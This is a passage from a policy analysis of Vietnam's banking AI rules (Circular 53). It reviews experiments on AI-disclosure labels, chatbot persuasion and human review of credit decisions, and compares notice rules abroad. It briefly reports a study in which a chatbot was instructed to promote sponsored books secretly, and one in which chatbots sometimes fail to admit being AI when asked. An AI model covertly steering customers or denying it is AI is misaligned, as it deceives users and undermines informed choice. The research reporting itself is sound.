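The two researchers acknowledge in an article for the University of Arizona that it is an open question whether the penalty will fade. In their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) gave participants written scenarios and found that disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical. It then made the person seem less committed to the job and less authentic, and trust fell. If this account is right, using AI should seem less unusual as it becomes normal in banking, but the suspicion that someone used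 it to avoid effort could last longer.

### Losing trust without spotting errors

Experiments on news suggest that disclosing AI use may make customers more sceptical of right answers as well as wrong ones. Darden Ideas to Action's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 people, in which the label "AI-generated" cut trust in a story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. A fall in trust would be useful if it made customers more sceptical of wrong answers in particular.

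Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes the right card fee to 95 customers and the wrong one to five. A notice that worked like the news label would make all 100 a little more doubtful without helping them tell whether their own quote was right. If that doubt led them to look up the fee, it would help the five who were misquoted and waste a little of the others' time.

### Labels that people notice and disregard

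Early research on AI labels and persuasion gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI. In another, participants rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. Two larger experiments have since found that labels have almost no effect on persuasion.

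Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a public policy. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed it, yet their support changed almost exactly as much as that of people who saw no label. The label also did not significantly affect how accurate they thought the message was. Older participants, however, reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

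Reading a message isn't the same as talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested live conversations in late July 2026. A chatbot argued for a policy with 1,500 British adults, who fell into three groups:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| An "AI-generated" label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
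| The same label, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

In the second group, 97.8 per cent remembered the label. It failed to reduce persuasion, probably because people already knew what it disclosed. In every group, including the one without a notice, 98 to 99 per cent knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost three in ten of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

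This may explain why a notice seems to have a large effect on the phone and a small one in a text chat. Most people in a text chat have already guessed that they are talking to AI, but a convincing voice on the phone can pass for a person, so callers learn something new from the notice. None of these experiments compared the two channels directly, and they measured different outcomes, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is right, the notice in Circular 53 will matter much more on hotlines than in banking apps.

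The third group's result matters more for customers. Telling participants what the chatbot was trying to do cut its influence roughly in half, while disclosing its identity did not. A bank's equivalent would be a notice such as "This assistant is AI, and the bank has told it to recommend our credit card." No report of the circular mentions a duty to disclose this kind of information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect might wear off with repetition. Their participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so the experiment could not measure how many people would have left the chat on seeing the notice.

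### An experiment with real purchases

A test with book buyers is closer to selling financial products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so participants who chose blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

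| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

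The accuracy figures give a score of zero to anyone who noticed no promotion. The warning and labels roughly doubled accuracy, but the fall in sponsored choices, from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, was too small to rule out chance. More than half of the people who knew the chatbot would promote certain books still chose one of them.

The researchers then offered participants a dollar in place of the book. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so people the chatbot had persuaded valued their choice about as much as anyone else. Once participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in all three groups that had faced active persuasion, including the group with the warning and the labels. Some members of that group seem to have seen the information without applying it to their own choice.

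The labels disclosed a commercial interest, yet they had a much smaller effect than the disclosure of intent in the British experiment. One likely reason is that the British participants read the chatbot's actual instructions, while the book buyers saw only a general warning and a one-word tag. The stakes were also low, because a sponsored novel may be as enjoyable as any other. A customer choosing a loan has more to lose and might pay closer attention, but this experiment can't show whether that happens. The question has practical relevance for TPBank, whose assistant T'AioX suggests suitable services to customers.

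Customers who miss the notice can still ask the chatbot whether it is a person, but it won't always tell them that it is AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) put that question to text and voice systems in ordinary conversations, in role-play and under pressure to deny being AI. How often the systems disclosed that they were AI varied considerably between providers, and between text and voice. A bank that gives its chatbot a human name and personality should test how it answers this question before launch, in Vietnamese and on the phone.

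### Is the notice too costly, or pointless?

Banks could object that the notice drives customers away or that customers ignore it, but it is difficult to argue both. If a notice cuts sales by four-fifths, customers are clearly not ignoring it. If they do ignore it, the only burden on the bank is including one sentence.

The first objection is strongest for unsolicited sales calls, where Luo and colleagues found their large effect. The usual reply is that the rule exists to let customers make an informed choice, even if banks then sell less. The experiment supports this reply. If about four in five buyers would have declined had they known the caller was an AI, the information mattered to them, and the company made those sales only because they lacked it.

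Some of those customers may have turned down a product that suited them because of an unfair prejudice against the software. This is a real drawback, but a bank can reduce it by offering a human caller or building a better chatbot. A bank that disclosed alone might lose customers to one that didn't, but its competitors are under the same rule, so a customer who dislikes AI calls will hear the same notice everywhere.

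The second objection applies mainly to text chat. One defence of the notice is that a customer who knows she is dealing with AI and carries on has made an informed choice, so unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the notice failed. That is true, but if nearly everyone already knows, the notice contributes little to their choice. It helps the few who don't know. If 1 per cent of the five million customers of Cake, the digital bank, mistook its chatbot for a person, that would be 50,000 people. The share may well be higher than in the British sample, whose members had all signed up for online studies.

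A notice might also prompt customers to ask for a human employee, which would raise a bank's wage bill rather than reduce its sales. This may be the effect hotline managers most need to know about. At VIB, a rush of such requests would bring back the unanswered calls that led the bank to adopt AI. The published results of these experiments don't include how often customers asked for a person.

### Bankers who overrule AI

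A human reviewer may confirm a wrong decision or overturn a right one. The largest experiment on lending, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found both problems. Its participants were 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources.

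The borrowers were 528 members of the public who had earlier played a lending game. Each received 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and then decided how much to return to the lender. The bankers saw details such as income, age, gender and nationality for 12 pairs of these borrowers and chose one from each pair. The bankers' pay depended on what one of their chosen borrowers had returned. The human resources staff made similar choices about job applicants.

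Some participants decided alone. Others received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, as participants followed the two systems equally. Even when the AI's output clearly pointed to one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. When they overrode it, they tended to follow their own preferences. Without AI, participants had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI.

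In follow-up interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted better guidance on when to overrule the AI. Participants in a University of Washington experiment on hiring deferred to the AI more. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices reflected the bias of simulated AI recommendations. Human involvement did not reliably remove the bias in either study.

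Bankers who saw an AI's risk estimates were about as accurate as the AI itself in an experiment at a large German savings bank. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, had 27 bankers each assess ten personal loans as possible investments, first alone and then after seeing the AI's estimate. The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70 per cent of the time and were on average three percentage points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few bankers and only 24 loans in the pool, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

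### Customers trust a decision more when a person is involved

Of these studies, the second half of the German experiment comes closest to an ordinary bank customer's experience. The participants were 130 visitors to two bank branches. For each of ten loans, Yang and colleagues gave each participant €100 and let them decide whether to invest it, first without advice and then with it. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker working with an AI.

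On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers followed the joint advice of the banker and AI 79.2 per cent of the time and the advice of the AI alone 68.3 per cent of the time. A third group received the joint advice under the banker's name only, and followed it about as often as those who knew about the AI. Disclosing the use of AI therefore did not measurably reduce how often customers followed the banker's advice. This result is more encouraging for banks than Schilke and Reimann's findings, but it comes from a much smaller sample.

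An additional online experiment suggested that people followed the banker because a human made them feel more comfortable, not because they expected better advice. That comfort helped customers in the branches because seven of the ten recommendations were right, but it would have lost them money if the advice had been bad.

Human review may therefore not protect customers as intended. Applicants may accept a refusal more readily once a person has confirmed it, even if that person added nothing. Complaints could then fall without the bank correcting any mistakes, and a supervisor who counted only complaints would mistake this for success.

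### When reviewers catch mistakes

AI help can make reviewers more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers debt cases in which a creditor asks a court to rule against a debtor who has not responded. Reviewers checked whether the creditor's papers met the requirements. Unaided reviewers were right 78 per cent of the time about the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing, and AI help raised this by about ten percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, reviewers who had seen its recommendation tended to do slightly worse than those who had not.

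That small weakness matters more for complaints than for routine decisions, because complaints are likely to involve a higher share of AI mistakes. People with a good case have more reason to complain. A sensible precaution is for the reviewer to read the applicant's documents and reach a provisional view before seeing the score.

Other research is mixed on whether people correct an algorithm's errors. Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report that people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The same article notes that British child welfare experts did correct an algorithm's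 errors.

Judges also vary in how they use algorithmic advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Real judges in another study followed an algorithm's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using additional information well. But in sentencing, departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with race, and Black defendants received longer sentences.

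*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) raises a similar concern about loans. In one of its scenarios, a model would approve an applicant, but a biased lender overrules it. Circular 53 gives some protection against this because the review it requires comes after a customer complains. If the AI has already refused someone, a review is unlikely to leave them worse off. The danger is greater where employees check every loan before the bank decides.

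### Applying the results to Vietnamese banks

Bankers are most likely to quote the 79.7 per cent fall in purchases, but that figure comes from unsolicited calls, and few of the services that Vietnamese banks have publicised work that way. Someone who rings VIB about a lost card needs an answer and will probably stay on the line whether a person or an AI gives it. A bank that uses AI to sell loans by phone should expect disclosure to reduce its sales, perhaps by a lot, but a seven-year-old figure from a single company can't be used to forecast how much.

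The results for text chat probably transfer better, since a banking app's assistant looks much like the chatbots in these experiments, but the participants were mostly British or American and used to answering online surveys. Many Vietnamese customers are also used to apps, though Mobile Money users may have much less experience with chatbots. The evidence from Asia comes from one financial company's customers and from Chinese truck drivers, and neither group represents Vietnamese bank customers.

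The experiments on reviewers may understate how well human review under Circular 53 can work. Most participants had only a new case and an AI's advice on it, while a reviewer handling a complaint may also have a receipt, a bank statement or an explanation from the customer. Extra information of this kind seems to be what lets people do better than an algorithm. A refused applicant therefore has a much better chance than these experiments suggest if she can prove that she paid on time, but not if she can only say that the decision feels unfair.

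Bank employees have an incentive to confirm a loan refusal, because they may have to answer for a bad loan but are unlikely to be blamed for upholding the refusal. A participant in an experiment who backed the wrong borrower lost only a few euros. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidance on when to overrule AI and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Reports of the circular mention neither measure.

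Banks could fill some of these gaps cheaply. A hotline could alternate between two wordings of the notice that both satisfy the circular, and count how many callers hang up, ask for an employee or call again with the same question. To test its reviewers, a bank could slip 50 old files with known errors into their queue and count how many they correct. If they corrected only five, the bank would know that its review was mostly a formality, which it could not learn from the number of complaints.

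## Similar rules in other countries

The European Union and South Korea both introduced AI notice duties in 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. Financial regulators in Singapore and Hong Kong acted earlier, in 2018 and 2019, but issued guidance instead of detailed rules. These examples are therefore more useful for deciding how to write a notice rule than for judging whether one works.

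### What counts as notice in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design the system so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. A bank that puts a chatbot into service under its own name is normally the provider, as it is under Vietnam's AI Law. Chatbots already in use had to comply from the same date as new ones, whereas older Vietnamese systems reportedly have until March 2027 to meet Circular 53.

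The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as an adequate notice. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but they answer several questions that the press reports of Circular 53 do not.

| What the bank does | Is it enough by itself? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's first message says that it is AI | Usually |
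| The voice bot says at the start of the call that it is AI | Usually |
| A special tone plays before the voice bot speaks | No |
| The chatbot calls itself an "assistant" | No |
| The website says "Services on this website use AI" | No |
| The terms and conditions mention AI | No |

A Vietnamese bank that relies on the phrase "virtual assistant" to tell customers they are using AI would have a weak case in Europe. TPBank's description of T'AioX as an "expert" would probably be no better.

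One notice at the start of a session is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled, such as in financial advice, insurance and complaints handling. A chatbot that explains a card fee might need only one notice, while one that recommends a loan might need several. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks, which is useful because experiments have found that chatbots don't always do so.

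### Obvious cases and human go-betweens

European providers do not have to give notice if the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. This could have exempted most bank chatbots. In the British experiment on political persuasion, nearly everyone recognised the chatbot as AI even without a label.

The Commission interprets the exception much more narrowly. It says the exception should apply only where "there is almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience, and that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one. If the audience includes children, elderly people or people who know little about AI, the provider must allow for them. Under the guidelines, a coding tool for professional developers is an obvious case, but a help-desk chatbot is not if users may think a person wrote its answers. A retail bank could rarely use the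 exception because it serves the general public.

Circular 53 has no reported exception for obvious AI, which makes it simpler to apply.

Under the guidelines, this rule does not require a bank to tell customers about AI that only helps a call-centre employee communicate, because the customers are not interacting with it directly. But the bank must disclose AI-written replies unless they have been "properly reviewed and sent by humans", even if an employee could step in. An employee who only clicks to approve each reply would have trouble meeting that test. The SBV could adopt the same test.

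Face checks and other authentication systems fall outside the duty, so a European bank would not have to give this notice for eKYC. Emotion recognition has a separate notice duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says organisations must tell people about it whether the software analyses them live or afterwards, but need not explain its purpose. This duty resembles the clause in Vietnam's February draft that the SBV may have dropped.

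### Credit scoring in the European Union

The EU and Vietnam define high-risk lending systems differently. Under the AI Act, a system for judging a person's creditworthiness is high-risk unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The size of the loan doesn't matter, so an applicant for 40 million dong, who falls below Circular 53's threshold, would have the same protection as an applicant for 400 million. But the EU category covers only the scoring of individuals, while reports of Circular 53 give one threshold for all borrowers.

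Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Circular 53 appears to have no such requirement. Under the AI Act, a loan applicant would learn about the scoring model even if she never interacted with it and a loan officer made the final decision.

She will have to wait for it, however, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for this class of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It cites late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities as the reasons, saying these had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

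Even then, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use only if its design changes significantly after that date. A lender that launches a scoring model in November 2027 and makes no major changes to its design could avoid the high-risk rules for years. Vietnam gives older systems extra time to comply but does not exempt them.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers decisions "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so a bank can't avoid it by having a loan officer confirm the score. Vietnam's rules use the narrower phrase "automated decisions", which may let a bank avoid them this way.

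It is unclear whether this right already applies. The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But it postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply.

### Explanations and human help under EU consumer law

In the EU, a separate law, the new Consumer Credit Directive, covers most ordinary loans. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a financial regulation blog. Circular 53 had taken effect five days earlier. Article 18 of the directive, which Lawplayer reproduces, lets a borrower ask for human intervention if the lender used automated processing to assess her. She can also get a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give her own view, and ask the lender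 to review its decision.

The European Parliament summarises the right as applying whenever the assessment "involves automated processing", so a score on a loan officer's screen would be enough. The directive also requires a lender that refuses an application to tell the applicant, where relevant, that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. Under Circular 53, as reported, an applicant might never find out that automated processing was used. The directive works through national laws, so borrowers in countries that are late in passing them may not yet be able to use these rights.

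European customers can also ask for a person before they sign a contract. The European Union's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023), which covers financial services sold at a distance, has applied since 19 June 2026. The European Parliament explains that if a firm uses a chatbot or automated advice, the customer can ask for human help to understand how the contract would affect her finances. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) describes Ireland's version as a right to speak to a person instead of an AI chatbot when buying online or by phone.

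No report of Circular 53 mentions a right like the European one. The European right concerns buying a product, so it might not help a customer who only wants to ask about a fee. It would help when a chatbot is selling a customer a loan, which is where Vietnamese customers seem most exposed.

### South Korea's advance notice

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance if a product or service is based on generative AI or on what the Act calls high-impact AI. High-impact AI includes loan-screening systems, so the duty covers decisions that customers can't see as well as chatbots.

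A requirement to give notice "in advance" can be weak if it doesn't specify how soon before the conversation the notice must come. The science ministry's draft decree of November 2025 would have let companies give notice in a contract, a manual or the terms of service, as well as on screen. Under such a rule, a customer could accept the terms in January and talk to a chatbot in June without any further notice about AI. Vietnam's February draft had the same weakness if read literally, but the reported wording of Circular 53, "from the start", avoids it.

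The ministry's draft also excused companies from giving notice when their use of AI was obvious or purely internal. For high-impact systems, the Act also requires companies to explain results as far as technically possible and to have people supervise the system. The maximum fine for failing to give notice is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

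### Guidance in Singapore and Hong Kong

In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in AI. They call on firms to disclose their use of AI proactively as part of general communication with customers. On request, firms should explain what data they used to make a decision and how the data affected it, and customers should have a way to appeal. The principles don't require a notice at the start of each conversation, so a page on a bank's website might be enough.

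In November 2025 MAS proposed more detailed guidelines on managing AI risk, with a 12-month transition period. Under the proposal, firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and match controls to the risk of each one. This is closer to Circular 53's internal requirements than to its customer notice. It is unclear whether MAS has since issued a final version.

Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), has gone further on what banks should tell and offer customers. In November 2019 it told banks to make clear to customers, before providing a service, that AI powers it. In a second circular, in August 2024, it said banks should disclose the use, purpose and limitations of generative AI and, as far as practicable, let customers opt out or ask for a person to intervene. Where a bank can't offer an opt-out, customers should be able to ask for a review.

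The 2024 circular is closer than the others to what the experiments support, because it covers the AI's purpose as well as its use. A bank could still meet the HKMA's request by stating a vague purpose such as "to assist you", which would probably achieve little.

### How the rules compare

The EU column combines the AI Act with the two consumer directives. The penalty shown there is for breaking Article 50.

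| | Circular 53, as reported | European Union | South Korea | Singapore (2018) | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Binding | Binding, with advisory guidelines | Binding | Advisory | Supervisory guidance |
| **Moment of notice** | From the start | By the first interaction | In advance | No set moment | Before the service |
| **Exceptions** | None reported | Obvious AI; some crime detection | Obvious AI; internal use (draft decree) | Firm's judgment | Bank's judgment |
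| **Explanation** | On request, for automated decisions | On request, for consumer credit | Duty for high-impact AI | On request | On request |
| **Human review** | After a complaint | On request, for consumer credit | General supervision by people | Way to appeal | On request |
| **Cap on AI payments** | 100 million dong a day for individuals, 500 million for organisations | None | None | None | None |
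| **Penalty** | None reported | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Up to 30 million won | None specific | None specific |

Vietnam's caps on AI payments have no counterpart in the other columns. The nearest rule in the European Commission's guidelines requires an AI agent that makes purchases or enters into contracts to tell the people it deals with that it is AI and whom it acts for. It must also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when the user authorises something. This would help a customer notice what her assistant is doing, but it wouldn't limit her loss if she missed the message.

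Other laws restrict AI payments indirectly. EU payment law, for example, requires customers to authenticate most electronic payments, whether a person or software prepares them. The SBV still had no foreign model to copy when it chose Vietnam's amounts, and other regulators may learn from them.

### The enforcement record

No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50, which is only four months old. National regulators do most of the enforcement and can act on a complaint from anyone affected. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a banking group with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million could owe up to €600,000.

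South Korea's promised grace period runs until at least January 2027, so its notice duty has not really been tested either. In 2024, Singapore's MAS reviewed how selected banks managed AI risk, and it published good practices that December. The review covered internal controls and did not measure how many customers knew they were dealing with AI. Neither the EU nor the Asian regulators seem to have published a count of bank chatbots that give proper notice.

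Regulators have more experience with explanations, because the EU's data protection law has given people rights over automated decisions since 2018. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain why its software had refused a customer a credit card. The customer had a good credit record and a regular high income, but when he asked about the refusal, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for similarly failing to explain automated refusals of credit card applications.

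Both cases involved customers who knew or suspected that software had refused them and pressed for an answer. They show how a bank may reply when it thinks nobody will check. They are also evidence that a duty to explain can be effective when an outside authority is willing to punish vague replies, but Vietnamese customers may have no such authority to turn to.

The EU's Court of Justice also made the duty to explain more practical in February 2025, in a case about a customer refused a mobile phone contract. It held that giving someone a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, and suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A bank can find this out by rerunning its model with different data.

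### Binding rules or guidance

Supporters of detailed rules argue that such rules make duties clear and treat firms alike. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that the guidelines on Article 50 would help companies meet their obligations and help citizens "know when they are interacting with AI" (European Commission, 2026). The guidelines' stated aim is to help authorities and firms apply the law in a "consistent, effective, proportionate and uniform manner". The SBV similarly said that Circular 53 would give Vietnamese banking a single framework.

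Holding all banks to the same rule matters especially for sales calls, because when one bank discloses its AI, guidance alone gives its competitors little reason to do the same. A binding rule solves this problem only if someone enforces it.

The case for guidance is that AI and its uses vary too much for one set of instructions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has argued for a proportionate approach, in which firms take more care over decisions that matter more to customers. Guidance is also easier to revise. A rule written in 2020 that required a line of text in a chat window would not have covered an AI agent that makes payments.

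The EU's AI Act originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. In July 2026 the EU replaced this with a softer duty to support staff in learning about AI, because the strict version did not suit every company and particularly burdened smaller ones. The change is evidence that detailed duties can be too burdensome. Vietnam's people's credit funds could make the same complaint about audits and supplier checks.

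The EU postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring by 16 months but kept the original date for the chatbot notice rule. This supports treating the two differently. A notice costs little and is easy to check, so there is a good case for requiring it of every bank. Testing and documenting a credit model is much harder, so a small lender may need more time or simpler requirements.

Banks in Hong Kong are also under pressure to follow guidance, even when no specific fine applies, because a bank that ignores its supervisor's circular can expect questions at its next inspection. This pressure works better on banks than on companies without a regular supervisor, which may be one reason financial regulators use guidance more readily than legislators do.

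The EU combines a short binding duty with advisory examples, which seems the most useful model for Vietnam's notice rule. The SBV could publish its own list of acceptable and unacceptable notices, in Vietnamese and for chat and phone, without amending Circular 53. If it did so before 1 March 2027, banks could use the list when they update their older chatbots and hotlines.
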